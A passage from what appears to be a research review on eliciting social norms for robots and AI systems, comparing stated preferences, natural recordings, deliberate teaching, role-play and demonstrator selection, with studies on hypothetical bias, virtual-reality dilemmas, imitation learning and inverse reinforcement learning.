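The study is small, and the simulator did not move, which may have affected how fast the cars seemed. Students could only pick the best of four styles, and their preferences varied with the traffic situation. Students may also have assumed a style was their own because they enjoyed the ride, which could also explain the 0.86 correlation. Still, the main result has influenced later designs. *MAVERIC* (2023) cites it as a reason not to rely on mimicry, and presents a system that can adjust a car's style relative to the driver's own.

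The same problem could easily arise with norms. Someone who is late for a meeting may squeeze between two colleagues, yet still mind when a robot squeezes between her and a colleague. Her annoyance is better evidence of the injunctive norm than her walking, which is evidence of the descriptive norm.

### How well stated choices predict real ones

A choice between two films is still about an imagined situation, so it counts as a stated preference. Economists have studied such choices for decades because they use surveys to value things with no market price, such as access to a beach. They call the gap between hypothetical and real choices "hypothetical bias" and often measure it by dividing what people say they would pay by what they actually pay.

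Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 ratios of stated to actual values from 28 studies. The mean was 2.60 but the median was only 1.35, because a few ratios were very large, with the highest at 25. In other reviews, the average ranges from well below that mean to above it. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports that stated values averaged 3.2 times actual ones across 159 comparisons, and *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* reports about twice across 462 observations. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that stated values were only 21% higher on average. People usually overstate what they would pay, but no single correction factor would work everywhere.

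The reviews also conflict on whether comparisons help. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods overstated what people would pay by more than direct questions did.

For norms, what people are choosing about matters more. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. They describe a pair of experiments in which people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign, but showed no significant bias when the choice concerned a voucher for themselves. The experimenters attributed this difference to people liking to see themselves as good. People probably give similarly flattering answers to questions about norms.

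Haghani and colleagues also report that many studies found bias in the total amount people said they would pay, or in whether they would buy at all, but not in how they traded one attribute against another. The weight w is such a trade-off, so "how long a detour should the robot take to avoid interrupting?" is probably a better question than "how much do you mind being interrupted?" People may also answer more truthfully when they believe their answers could affect a real decision, so if the robot will follow office workers' choices, it makes sense to tell them.

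Economists treat the real payment as the correct answer, but this approach does not fully apply to norms. A person who says that one should go round, and then cuts through, may have mispredicted her own behaviour, or she may have described the injunctive norm correctly and then broken it. How researchers should record demonstrations also depends on whether people make the same moral choices in staged situations as on paper.

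### Which method to use

The researcher should still start by asking, and should include a question about times when the rule failed. Even an incomplete answer can help her decide which features to film or record.

Comparisons work well when people recognise the right behaviour when they see it, only a few weights are unknown, and the researcher can produce at least one acceptable example for each pair. They are especially useful when people will experience the behaviour themselves, as passengers do. If every example is bad, as with the emails from the untrained model, starting with a demonstration is better.

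Watching is most useful when many details interact or when nobody knows which factors to compare. It works best when the behaviour is easy to perform and people would be content to see it copied. Existing recordings reduce the effort required, but the researcher should check that a model with access to them does better than one without.

Combining all three methods seems best for the corridor. The researcher could ask office workers what matters, record ordinary walks to estimate w roughly, and then show films with detours of about that length to the people who will share the corridor with the robot. The films would help correct for walkers who were in a hurry, and for differences between what people do and what they will tolerate from a robot.

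Stated answers can also help researchers interpret recordings. Suppose impatient people tend to use the narrower of two corridors. They would cut between talkers more often there, and the narrow corridor would seem to be the cause. Méango (2023), in *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices*, proposes a method for this kind of problem. Here, the researcher would ask people how likely they are, from 0 to 100, to cut through in each of several imagined situations, then compare real behaviour in the two corridors among people who gave similar answers. The answers can be poor predictions as long as they reflect the traits that influence both which corridor people use and whether they cut through. The researcher needs at least as many imagined situations as there are such traits.

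When the methods disagree, the researcher should find out why before averaging the results. If people say that you should never walk between people who are talking, but do it in a dormitory and do not mind a robot doing it there, their stated rule is missing an exception. If they do it themselves but object when the robot does, the robot should not copy them.

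## Recording natural behaviour, deliberate teaching or role-play

A researcher can get a demonstration in three ways. She can put up a camera in the corridor and record whoever comes past, ask someone to show the robot how to get past two people who are talking, or have two colleagues stand and chat while a volunteer walks to the door. The third way produces an enacted demonstration, meaning one given in a staged, simulated or role-played situation. Laboratory games also produce enacted demonstrations, since players make real choices within invented rules.

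Recording natural behaviour gives the most direct evidence of the descriptive norm. People are in a real hurry, the talkers are real colleagues, and the camera records details that nobody would think to stage. But the researcher has to wait for the right situations, and some are rare. People probably give two people talking much more room when one of them is in tears, but a month of film might not contain a single case. People who know they are being filmed may also be more considerate than usual.

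Less obviously, ordinary behaviour is poor evidence of what people are free to do. Someone who walks round two silent strangers may have felt free to walk between them. A person trying to teach can remove this ambiguity by walking between them on purpose.

### How people behave when they mean to teach

Someone cooking a chicken for dinner washes her hands and carries on cooking. If a beginner is watching, she may wash them slowly and make sure he sees. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses an example like this to distinguish doing a task from showing how to do it. Its model of a teacher has three steps.

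1. Doing. An ordinary person usually chooses the better action but sometimes slips. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes it and then carries on as well as possible. The number λ is larger for more careless people.
2. Observing. A learner sees a path and assumes that an ordinary person took it. By Bayes' rule, the learner's probability for a reward function R is proportional to how likely an ordinary person with that reward function would be to take the path, multiplied by how plausible R was beforehand.
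3. Showing. The teacher imagines this learner and favours paths that would lead it to the right answer. Her probability of taking a path is proportional to P(R | path)^α, where P(R | path) is the learner's probability for the true reward function after seeing the path. The larger α is, the more she favours informative paths.

A good teacher therefore picks examples that rule out other interpretations. The numbers 2, 2 and 2 are all even, but someone explaining "even number" would do better with 2, 18 and 202.

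*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a small example. A robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to find out whether it may also cross the grass. It starts by giving each answer a probability of 1/2. An ordinary person walks on the grass half the time if it is allowed, and always keeps to the pavement if it isn't. If the robot sees her on the pavement, its probability that the grass is off limits rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If it sees her on the grass, it knows that the grass is allowed. A teacher who knows that the grass is allowed will therefore prefer to walk on it, and with α = 2 she does so 90% of the time.

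Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with about 60 people each. In the first, people moved through a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one approach made the destination clearer. The people who were teaching used it 1.8 times per goal on average, out of at most three, compared with 1.1 times for the others. They did this even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

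The second experiment is closer to learning a norm. Players crossed a grid of coloured tiles, and the researchers told them whether each of three colours was safe or would lose them two points. White tiles were always safe. People who were just playing took efficient routes. People who were teaching wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard IRL algorithm that did not account for teaching recovered the true rewards better from the teachers' paths than from the others'.

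Teaching took little effort in this game, and both groups won about the same number of points. People may put less effort into teaching when they have to walk up and down a real corridor. A machine that directly copied the teachers' paths would also copy the loops, so the researcher should record which demonstrators were teaching.

For tacit norms, the bigger limitation is that the players knew the rule they were teaching. Someone with a tacit norm may not know which alternatives the learner needs to rule out. If she has never noticed that she treats silent strangers differently from people who are talking, she will not think to demonstrate the difference. Like Polanyi's cyclist, she may also find it hard to behave normally once she thinks about it. Teaching probably works best for norms that people can state in outline, when they know what matters but not how much. It should also reflect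 the injunctive norm more than actual behaviour, because few people would teach a robot to squeeze between colleagues, even if they do it themselves.

### When the learner misreads the demonstrator

If the robot watching the pavement assumes that the walker is a teacher with α = 2, seeing her there raises its probability that the grass is off limits to 91%, because a teacher would probably have used the grass if it were allowed. But if she was just walking to work, the probability should be 67%, and the robot may have learned a prohibition that does not exist. The opposite mistake, treating a teacher as an ordinary walker, is milder and leaves the robot at 67% when it could have reached 91%.

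Milli and Dragan prove that a similar asymmetry holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same goal. Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary demonstrator is never worse than mistaking an ordinary demonstrator for a teacher. They assume that the learner responds as well as possible to the kind of demonstrator it expects, so with an ordinary demonstrator, a learner that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well as one that expects teaching. They also assume that a learner expecting ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary demonstrator.

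Deliberate teaching might not help a learner infer norms. Suppose a walker would normally detour up to 5 metres to avoid an interruption, but takes an 8-metre detour to demonstrate the norm. A learner that assumes she is walking as usual will infer that w is at least 8.

Milli and Dragan then tried both kinds of learner on the coloured-tile data. As expected, the learner that assumed teaching did worst with people who were just playing. Surprisingly, it also did no better than the other learner with people who were trying to teach, and if anything slightly worse. One reason is that not everyone taught the way the model predicts. The teaching model fit only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the ordinary model did, while the ordinary model was the better fit for 90% of the people in the other group.

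This cannot be the whole explanation, because in simulations with the same 70:30 mixture, the learner that assumed teaching still found the right rewards 90% of the time, more often than the other learner did. Real people must also depart from the model in other ways.

Giving the learner a more accurate model of people's behaviour did not help either, and Milli and Dragan show how this can happen. A model can predict behaviour better by getting the frequency of unambiguous actions right, such as stepping on the grass, but the learner would have interpreted those actions correctly anyway. The learner's conclusions depend on how the model treats ambiguous actions, and it may treat those less accurately than before.

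It therefore seems sensible to ask people to teach, then interpret the recording as if they were behaving normally. This combination gave the most accurate inferences, although the data come from one simple game.

### What people say they would do, and what they do

Staging lets a researcher create situations that are too rare or harmful to wait for, and change one thing at a time, as in the paired films. But people may act differently in a staged situation than in a real one, and they may not act as they say they would.

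FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave people £20 and let them spend it on protecting a stranger from electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, they could pay up to £1 to weaken the shock, and a full £1 cancelled it. A random draw at the end multiplied whatever they had left by up to ten, so as much as £200 was at stake. After each decision, they watched the stranger's hand react on video. (The stranger was working with the researchers, and the videos were old recordings.)

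The 20 people who played for money kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people read a description and said what they would do. Their answers averaged £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep anything. People do not seem to expect this difference. Of 88 people surveyed, 74% expected players to keep less when the money and shocks were real.

The comparison is not quite fair, because people who read the description said once whether they would spend their £20 or keep it, while the players made 20 separate decisions, and small compromises add up. In a second study, the researchers made the imaginary version more detailed in steps. People kept more when they read a longer description, more again when they went through all 20 rounds on a computer, and more still when they also met the stranger and felt a mild sample shock. In this last version the money and the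 shocks in the game were still imaginary, but people kept almost exactly as much as those who played for real (p = 0.91). With 15 people in one group and 20 in the other, the true gap could still be a few pounds.

In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) recreated the footbridge dilemma in virtual reality. People wearing a headset had ten seconds to use a joystick to push a man off the bridge and save five others, or do nothing. Of 20 participants, most of them students, 70% pushed him. Among 20 others who read the dilemma, 20% called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public, and 63% pushed in virtual reality, compared with 10% who said they would.

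The scene may have encouraged people to push, because a voice told them that they could save the five by pushing the man and added "do it now, but it is your choice". Some may also have pushed out of curiosity, since nobody dies in virtual reality. However, their heart rates rose by about five beats a minute, and experience with video games made no difference. Not every study finds a gap between virtual reality and paper. Francis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on the side-track case in which most people chose to save the five in both, and *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, also reports conflicting results.

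In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), students saw one cage with five live mice and another with a single mouse, both wired to a shock machine. They had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would redirect a painful shock from the five to the one. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Of 83 who only read about the situation, 34% said they would not press it. No mouse received a shock, and the students who faced the cages were on average 55% sure that nothing would happen, so even the "real" version was to some extent staged. Most still found the decision very uncomfortable, and allowing for their scepticism did not change the results.

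| | On paper | Acted out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping money while a stranger gets shocks | Would keep £1.53 of £20 | Kept £12.52 |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to save five | 10% would push | 63% to 70% pushed in virtual reality |
| Redirecting a shock from five mice to one | 66% would | 84% did |

In all three cases, people were more willing to cause harm when they acted than when they answered on paper. But in the first case they did it for money, and in the other two to spare a larger number from harm. A researcher therefore cannot correct for enactment by assuming that it makes people more selfish.

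Bostyn and colleagues also had the students judge ten written dilemmas. These judgments predicted what people said about the imaginary mice but not what they did with the live ones. However, in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the two relationships did not differ significantly and that the study was too small to settle the matter. The written judgments did predict how much the students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable it made them.

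The people who kept £12.52 were probably not following a norm in favour of keeping the money. Many of them may have agreed with the written answer but given in to temptation. Compared with a written answer, a staged choice can therefore be a better guide to what people will do but a worse guide to what they approve of. Discomfort may be a sign that the two differ. I would ask demonstrators straight afterwards what they think they should have done.

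Being in the situation can also change that judgment. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, asked whether somebody in a game show should press a button, and varied whether that person was a player or a member of the audience. When they staged the show, more people thought a player should press it than thought an audience member should. When people only imagined the show, more thought an audience member should press it.

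### Why acting might bring out a tacit norm, or a stereotype

FeldmanHall and colleagues think that people who read a short description have to imagine the details, and fall back on their most prominent principle, not hurting anyone. That principle is also the one they can state. Gold and colleagues add that people who are calm tend to mispredict how they will react when they are emotional.

If this is right, acting should help with tacit norms in particular. A volunteer in the staged corridor has only a second or two to choose a route, which is too little time to formulate a principle. The talkers also react to her. One may glance up or lean back as she approaches, and she may slow down in response without noticing. A written description would probably leave out the glance because its writer would not know that it mattered.

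None of these experiments isolates timing or a partner's reaction, though. The closest is the step in which people met the stranger and felt the sample shock, and they then kept more money. A partner's presence does not reliably make people more considerate, it seems. (Another possibility is that the sample was so mild that people stopped worrying about the stranger.)

The participants in these experiments also acted as themselves, whereas role-play often asks people to be someone else, such as a nurse or an impatient manager. An actor who has never worked on a ward does not know how nurses move around a bed. She has to rely on what she has heard or seen on television, so she will probably act out norms that people can already state, and exaggerate them. Her performance could look like a rich demonstration but contain little more than an interview would. Even people playing themselves may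 put on good manners for the researcher.

Some precautions seem worth taking in role-play, although these studies do not test them. Real nurses should play the nurses, and the researcher should give them something else to concentrate on, such as carrying a full tray to the door, without mentioning the norm she is studying. She can also film a few unstaged cases and check that people keep similar distances in those and in the role-play.

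### Language models and stories in place of actors

Language models can produce role-played conversations far more cheaply than people can. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) used such conversations to make smaller models answer more like people in Britain, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan. Two copies of a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, played characters in everyday scenes, such as a tourist asking a security guard where the toilets are. Another model removed poor conversations. A model then labelled the intention behind each remark and whether the culture explained it, and the researchers trained the smaller models on both the conversations and the labels.

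They tested the smaller models on 44 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. For the model that improved most, the share of answers matching those of real respondents rose from 32% to 40%. The overall spread of answers in each country moved closer to the survey's for six of the seven models and slightly further away for one. Training the most improved model on conversations about maths made little difference, and role-played chats about cultural facts, such as festivals and food, did not help. The social content of the conversations therefore seems to matter.

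It is much less clear that the models learned anything tacit. The role-play instructions summarised each culture, describing China, for example, as "highly hierarchical, moderately collective". These summaries draw on earlier values research, including surveys, and the test was also a survey. The method may only have carried stated values from one format to another.

Stereotypes are a danger here, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In the scene with the tourist, the guard offers to walk him to the toilets, and the label attributes this to the respect that Chinese custom requires towards an older person. But the tourist is 45 and the guard is 35, and the offer could be ordinary helpfulness anywhere. When people from each country checked a small sample, Japanese raters accepted 92% of such cultural explanations and German raters 61%. Raters sometimes gave opposite verdicts on the same material.

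Stories are another substitute. In *Practical AI Value Alignment Using Stories*, Nahian (2023) trained models on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which one boy behaves badly and the other well. The models learned to classify a described or drawn action as acceptable or not, and to identify the norm involved. Nahian then trained agents in text-based games, rewarding them both for completing the task and for behaviour classified as acceptable. With the right balance between the two rewards, the agents still did their tasks and people saw their behaviour as more in line with social norms.

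A strip like this has an advantage over a camera in a corridor because it shows violations and marks them as wrong. A recording of considerate people contains few violations, and a learner cannot tell from people's paths alone which ones anybody minded. But writers of children's comics choose norms that adults want to teach and can put into a caption, so their stories have the same exaggeration and blind spots as a teaching demonstration. Novels and films not meant to teach manners might contain more tacit norms, mixed in with behaviour that the writer included for drama.

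### Whether role-play recovers norms people cannot state

None of these studies tests this. The experiments with shocks, headsets and mice show that people choose differently when they act than when they say what they would do, but they concern harm to others, a subject people can readily talk about. Liu and colleagues compare their models with survey answers, and Nahian works with norms that people have already written down.

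A test would have to start from a norm that people follow in matched cases but fail to explain, such as exactly when they will walk between two people. One group would state the rule as best they can, a second would act out the situations, and a third would judge cases the other two had not seen. The researcher would infer a norm from the acting and compare how well it and the stated rules predict the third group's judgments. A fourth group should act out the situations after reading the stated rules. If their paths match the second group's, the second group was probably just performing what people already say.

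## Choosing demonstrators: experts and non-experts

However they collect demonstrations, researchers have to decide whose behaviour to record. In imitation learning, this person is usually called "the expert", and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert as one or more agents who are proficient at the task. But someone can be proficient at a task without knowing the norms around it. A courier on his first day in a building may move fast and never bump into anyone, yet not know that people there mind when he walks between them. Someone who has worked there for ten years knows this, even if she handles a trolley badly. The courier has task skill, while the long-time worker has norm competence, meaning that she can tell in practice what the group approves of.

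Researchers can decide whether a case needs task skill or norm competence by imagining how the demonstration might go wrong. If a robot learning to serve tea spills it, the demonstrator probably lacked task skill, but if it pours perfectly and serves the guests in an order that offends them, she lacked norm competence. The corridor task needs almost no task skill because nearly everybody can get to the door, so the researcher can recruit anyone who belongs to the office. Steering a robot arm by keyboard takes more skill, and people in the study by Palan and colleagues struggled with it.

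People in a profession tend to acquire its skills and its norms together, so an experienced nurse is a natural demonstrator for a hospital robot. The researcher should still ask whose approval the norm depends on. Nurses know how to lift a patient safely, but patients may know better which ways of being lifted feel undignified.

A researcher can check a candidate's norm competence with the same matched pairs used to test whether the norm was tacit. If the candidate's judgments shift with the same factors as the group's, he is probably competent, even if he cannot explain them. He may still behave worse than he judges. If nobody has both technical skill and norm competence, a skilled operator can produce several versions and a member of the group can pick the acceptable ones.

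### How much task skill matters

The standard data on task skill come from robot arms. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people steer simulated arms by remote control. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. In a mixed group, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators each recorded 50. In the Square task, the arm had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The researchers trained plain behaviour cloning and a version that also uses information from the preceding steps. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

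| Demonstrations of Square | Plain | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator (200) | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Mixed group: two experienced (100) | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Mixed group: two inexperienced (100) | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Mixed group: those four together (200) | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Mixed group: all six (300) | 52.7% | 78.0% |

The operators' skill clearly mattered when the number of demonstrations was the same. But adding the inexperienced operators' recordings to the experienced ones made the plain learner worse and improved the one with memory. So whether inexperienced demonstrators hurt performance depends partly on the learner.

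Researchers have since proposed many ways to pick out good demonstrations. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports 16% higher success on a two-armed task after keeping only the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) selects demonstrations by their estimated effect on the trained policy and reports beating other selection methods by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on a real robot.

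*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It compared several selection rules on the mixed group's recordings, using Diffusion Policy, a newer learning method. Training on all 300 demonstrations of Square gave 79.7% success. Keeping the shortest half gave 76.5%, which was better than a random half (70.7%) but no better than keeping everything. The best rule kept three quarters of the data and reached 82.4%, but its true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 6.4. No rule did significantly better than using all the data on any task.

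Even selecting for skill did not help much. The shortest 75 demonstrations included 60 from the experienced operators and three from the inexperienced ones, yet they gave 63.0% success, against 62.5% for a random 75. The shortest demonstrations may have been too alike. But a rule that favoured varied paths selected 51 demonstrations from the inexperienced operators and two from the experienced ones, and success fell to 41.7%.

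The way policies were scored may explain some of the earlier gains. Xu and colleagues first used each policy's best result during training, with 50 attempts at each checkpoint. By that measure, training on the data chosen by one selection rule gave a success rate of 86.7%, compared with 76.7% for training on all the data. When they instead scored the final policy on 200 attempts, the rates were 79.5% and 80.5%. However, they tested simplified versions of some methods on small simulated tasks, so larger gains elsewhere could be real.

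Keeping everyone's recordings seems a sensible default for learning norms, and some of these filtering rules would be harmful. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes ranking demonstrations by the "spectral power" of their movements to filter out clumsy ones. Xu and colleagues show that this score equals the number of time steps multiplied by the sum of the squared positions, so it ranks demonstrations almost exactly by length (correlation 0.999 on Square). In the corridor, such a filter would keep the recordings of people who cut between the talkers and discard those of people who went round.

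### Whether experts know the norm better

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts with lay people on the social norms for responding to someone in distress. Three experts and a larger number of paid online crowd workers rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. The participants rated other people's behaviour rather than demonstrating their own.

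The experts agreed with each other fairly well, with a median kappa of 0.58. Agreement between the crowd and the experts was much lower, at 0.33 (the paper's discussion section gives 0.20). The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 measures. In 48% of the conversations the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the helper had shown understanding or validated the other person's feelings.

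The people who wanted help, however, gave ratings closer to the crowd's than to the experts' on six measures (median kappas of 0.33 and 0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people seeking help may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make them look more alike than they are. Still, the experts were applying a professional standard for good support, and it matched poorly with whether people felt supported. Experts are probably the right people to recruit if a machine is meant to meet that standard, but a researcher who wants it to avoid hurting people needs evidence from the people it will talk to.

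### Learning from people of uneven skill

A researcher who keeps every demonstrator's recordings can have the learning algorithm estimate how reliable each demonstrator is. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach.

1. Label each demonstration with the person who gave it.
2. Assume that there is one best policy, and that each person has a skill level ρ between 0 and 1. She follows the best policy to that extent and otherwise acts at random. With n possible actions, the probability that she takes a given action is ρ × (its probability under the best policy) + (1 − ρ)/n.
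3. Adjust the policy and everyone's skill levels together until the recorded actions are as likely as possible.

Suppose the best policy is always to go round the talkers. Someone with ρ = 0.8 then goes round with probability 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9. Skill can also vary with the situation, so the learner can rely more on one person in the corridor and another in the lift.

The method works well even when most demonstrators behave randomly. In a simulated task with moving obstacles, it earned an average reward of 0.91 when nine of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random, compared with 0.18 for behaviour cloning. With human demonstrations of Square, it averaged 66.4% success across seven mixtures of operators, compared with 61.6% for behaviour cloning with memory, although the two tied at 78.0% on the full data. It also estimated skill from chess endgames without seeing the players' ratings,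 and the estimates rose with the ratings across five groups.

But people who break a norm rarely act at random. Suppose eight people always cut between the talkers and two always go round. The recordings are most likely if cutting through is the best policy, the eight have perfect skill and the two choose their routes at random. The method would therefore rate the two considerate people as the least skilled demonstrators. It finds what people do consistently, which is the descriptive norm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) extends the idea to inferring rewards, with a separate rationality parameter (β) for how reliably each person chooses the better action. That alone would not solve the problem, because people who are consistently rude would get a high β.

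Ranking the demonstrations can solve this problem. In a method that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person ranks the recordings from worst to best, and the learner fits a reward function that gives the better recording in each pair a higher total. The recordings can all be poor, because the learner can extrapolate beyond the best one. If people rank a walk that brushes past the talkers above one that goes between them, and a walk that passes half a metre away above both, the learner may infer that a metre would be better still. It may also infer that ten metres would be better than one, so the researcher should include some walks that keep too far away.

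Ranking suits tacit norms because rankers need norm competence but no task skill, and demonstrators do not need to know the norm. It works less well when demonstrators are good at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that ranking cannot be applied to two people who are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks.

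Their own method needs neither a ranking nor a good demonstrator.

1. For each person, state the largest amount by which her behaviour could fall short of the best possible reward.
2. Keep every reward function under which she falls short by no more than that.
3. Keep only the reward functions that survive for everybody.
4. From those, choose one that separates the demonstrators most clearly from a policy that is known to be bad.

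The corridor shows how the limits combine. Going between the talkers scores −10 − w and going round scores −12. Suppose a careful colleague goes round, and the researcher is confident that his choice is at most 1 metre worse than the best. Going round is 2 − w metres worse than cutting through, so w must be at least 1. A colleague in a hurry cuts through, and the researcher allows that her choice may be up to 3 metres worse than the best. Cutting through is w − 2 metres worse than going round, so w can be at most 5. The choices of two imperfect people therefore place w between 1 and 5, and the researcher did not need to assume anything about how often they slip.

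Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, with 0 as a perfect score. Increasing the number of demonstrators from one to 20 reduced the shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard IRL method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it learned mostly from what the demonstrators did at the portals they did not understand. The same could happen in a hospital, where each worker knows only part of the building, such as a porter who knows the corridors or a nurse who knows the wards.

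The weak point is the choice of limits. If the researcher allows the hurried colleague only 1 metre, w can be at most 3, so the researcher cannot infer a true value of 4. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance. For a norm, that requires an independent way to check performance.

### What a beginner's mistakes can show

All these methods treat a demonstrator's skill as fixed, but a newcomer to the office gets better at following its norms. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows that waiting to observe her until she has settled in can waste information.

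In their example, a person chooses between two actions. One usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are switched. If they are switched half the time, the choice makes no difference. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so we can't infer from her choices which fruit she likes. A beginner doesn't know this, so if she gets a banana and then tries the other action, she probably wanted an apple. If she repeats the action, she probably likes bananas.

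To use this information, the learner keeps the demonstrations in order. For each possible reward function, it calculates how likely a beginner with that reward function would be to make the first attempt, how the outcome would change her expectations, how likely she would then be to make the second attempt, and so on. It then raises the probability of the reward functions that best predict the whole sequence.

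In the corridor, a newcomer might cut between two people who are talking, notice them stop, and go round them the next time. An experienced person who always goes round might be following the norm or might just like walking along the wall, so the newcomer's change of route is better evidence that the interruption mattered to her. Her mistake also provokes a reaction, which is evidence of disapproval that recordings of considerate people lack. Researchers should therefore record people's first days, note the order of their attempts, and keep the people they might interrupt in the frame.

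Mistaking a beginner for an experienced demonstrator can lead to poor inferences. Giles and Chan simulated demonstrators on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a blind guess had a 4% chance of being right. When the learning algorithm wrongly assumed that a beginner already knew the grid, it gave the true reward function a probability only slightly above 4%. It did about as badly when it treated an experienced demonstrator as a beginner. Beginners were more informative than experienced demonstrators only when demonstrators chose rather carelessly, and less informative when they chose carefully. The simulated beginners learned by simple formulas that Giles and Chan had written, whereas real newcomers also learn by watching others and asking questions. If researchers have no good model of how people learn, it is safer to give demonstrators time to practise and to analyse their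 early attempts separately.

### When competent people disagree

Two skilled demonstrators who know the norm can still act differently. Suppose two people are talking, and one colleague always passes behind the talker on the left while another always passes behind the talker on the right. Both routes are polite, but a learner that averages the colleagues' positions will send the robot between the talkers, which neither colleague would do.

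Averaging opinions can go wrong in the same way. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies that language models gave to messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists used the same instructions, their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30 across eight criteria, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

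Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural background. If one gives a reply 5 because it keeps the person talking and another gives it 1 because it does not mention a crisis line, the average is 3, the same as for a reply that both find mediocre. A model trained on such averages could learn to write replies that no psychiatrist would endorse. With only three raters, the study cannot show how common each approach is, but it does show that experts do not always share a single norm for a model to learn.

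*Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peschl, 2021) presents an early method for learning norms from demonstrations. Peschl assumed that the demonstrated norms were consistent, and noted that conflicts between them would make the inferred reward inaccurate. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that treats each demonstrator separately.

1. Infer a separate reward function from each person's demonstrations.
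2. Rescale the reward functions so that none dominates just because its numbers are larger.
3. Add them together, giving each a weight. At first, treat all weights as equally plausible.
4. Train an agent on the average of the plausible weights, and have somebody compare two examples of its behaviour, chosen in much the same way as in DemPref.
5. Update the weights and return to step 4.

MORAL combines rewards rather than paths, so it does not have to compromise between left and right by taking the middle. Peschl and colleagues prove that the resulting policy stays as close as possible, on a weighted average, to what each demonstrator would do. In effect, it multiplies their probabilities. Suppose the first demonstrator goes left 98% of the time and takes the middle and the right 1% of the time each, and the second does the same with left and right swapped. With equal weights, the combined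 policy goes left and right about 48% of the time each, and takes the middle, which both demonstrators avoid, only about 5% of the time.

The researchers tested this on a simulated grid where an agent had to deliver packages. One demonstrator helped people in need, another cleaned dirty tiles, and both avoided stepping on vases. After 25 comparisons, the agent usually divided its effort between delivering, helping and cleaning in roughly the requested proportions. In another test, they left out the deliveries and always preferred whichever example broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both demonstrators had avoided them and no weighting of the two could reward breaking them.

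The drawback of that protection is that no choice of weights will remove a bad habit that every demonstrator shares, such as cutting between people when late. The protection was also incomplete. The agent broke more vases when deliveries were weighted heavily, because the researchers' hand-written delivery reward did not account for them.

The demonstrators and the judge in these tests were software agents, and the judge answered by a fixed formula. Real people are less consistent, and when the researchers made 10% of the answers random, MORAL's agent matched the requested proportions much less well. MORAL also uses one person's answers to set the weights, so people who disagree must still decide whose answers to use. In an office, people who often stand and talk in the corridor may want different weights from people who are always hurrying through it. The researcher could give both groups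 the same comparisons to see whether their weights differ. If they do, the office has to decide which weights to use, because more demonstrations won't settle the disagreement.

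## Inferring the norm as a reward function

Once the researcher has her recordings, IRL turns them into a reward function in four steps.

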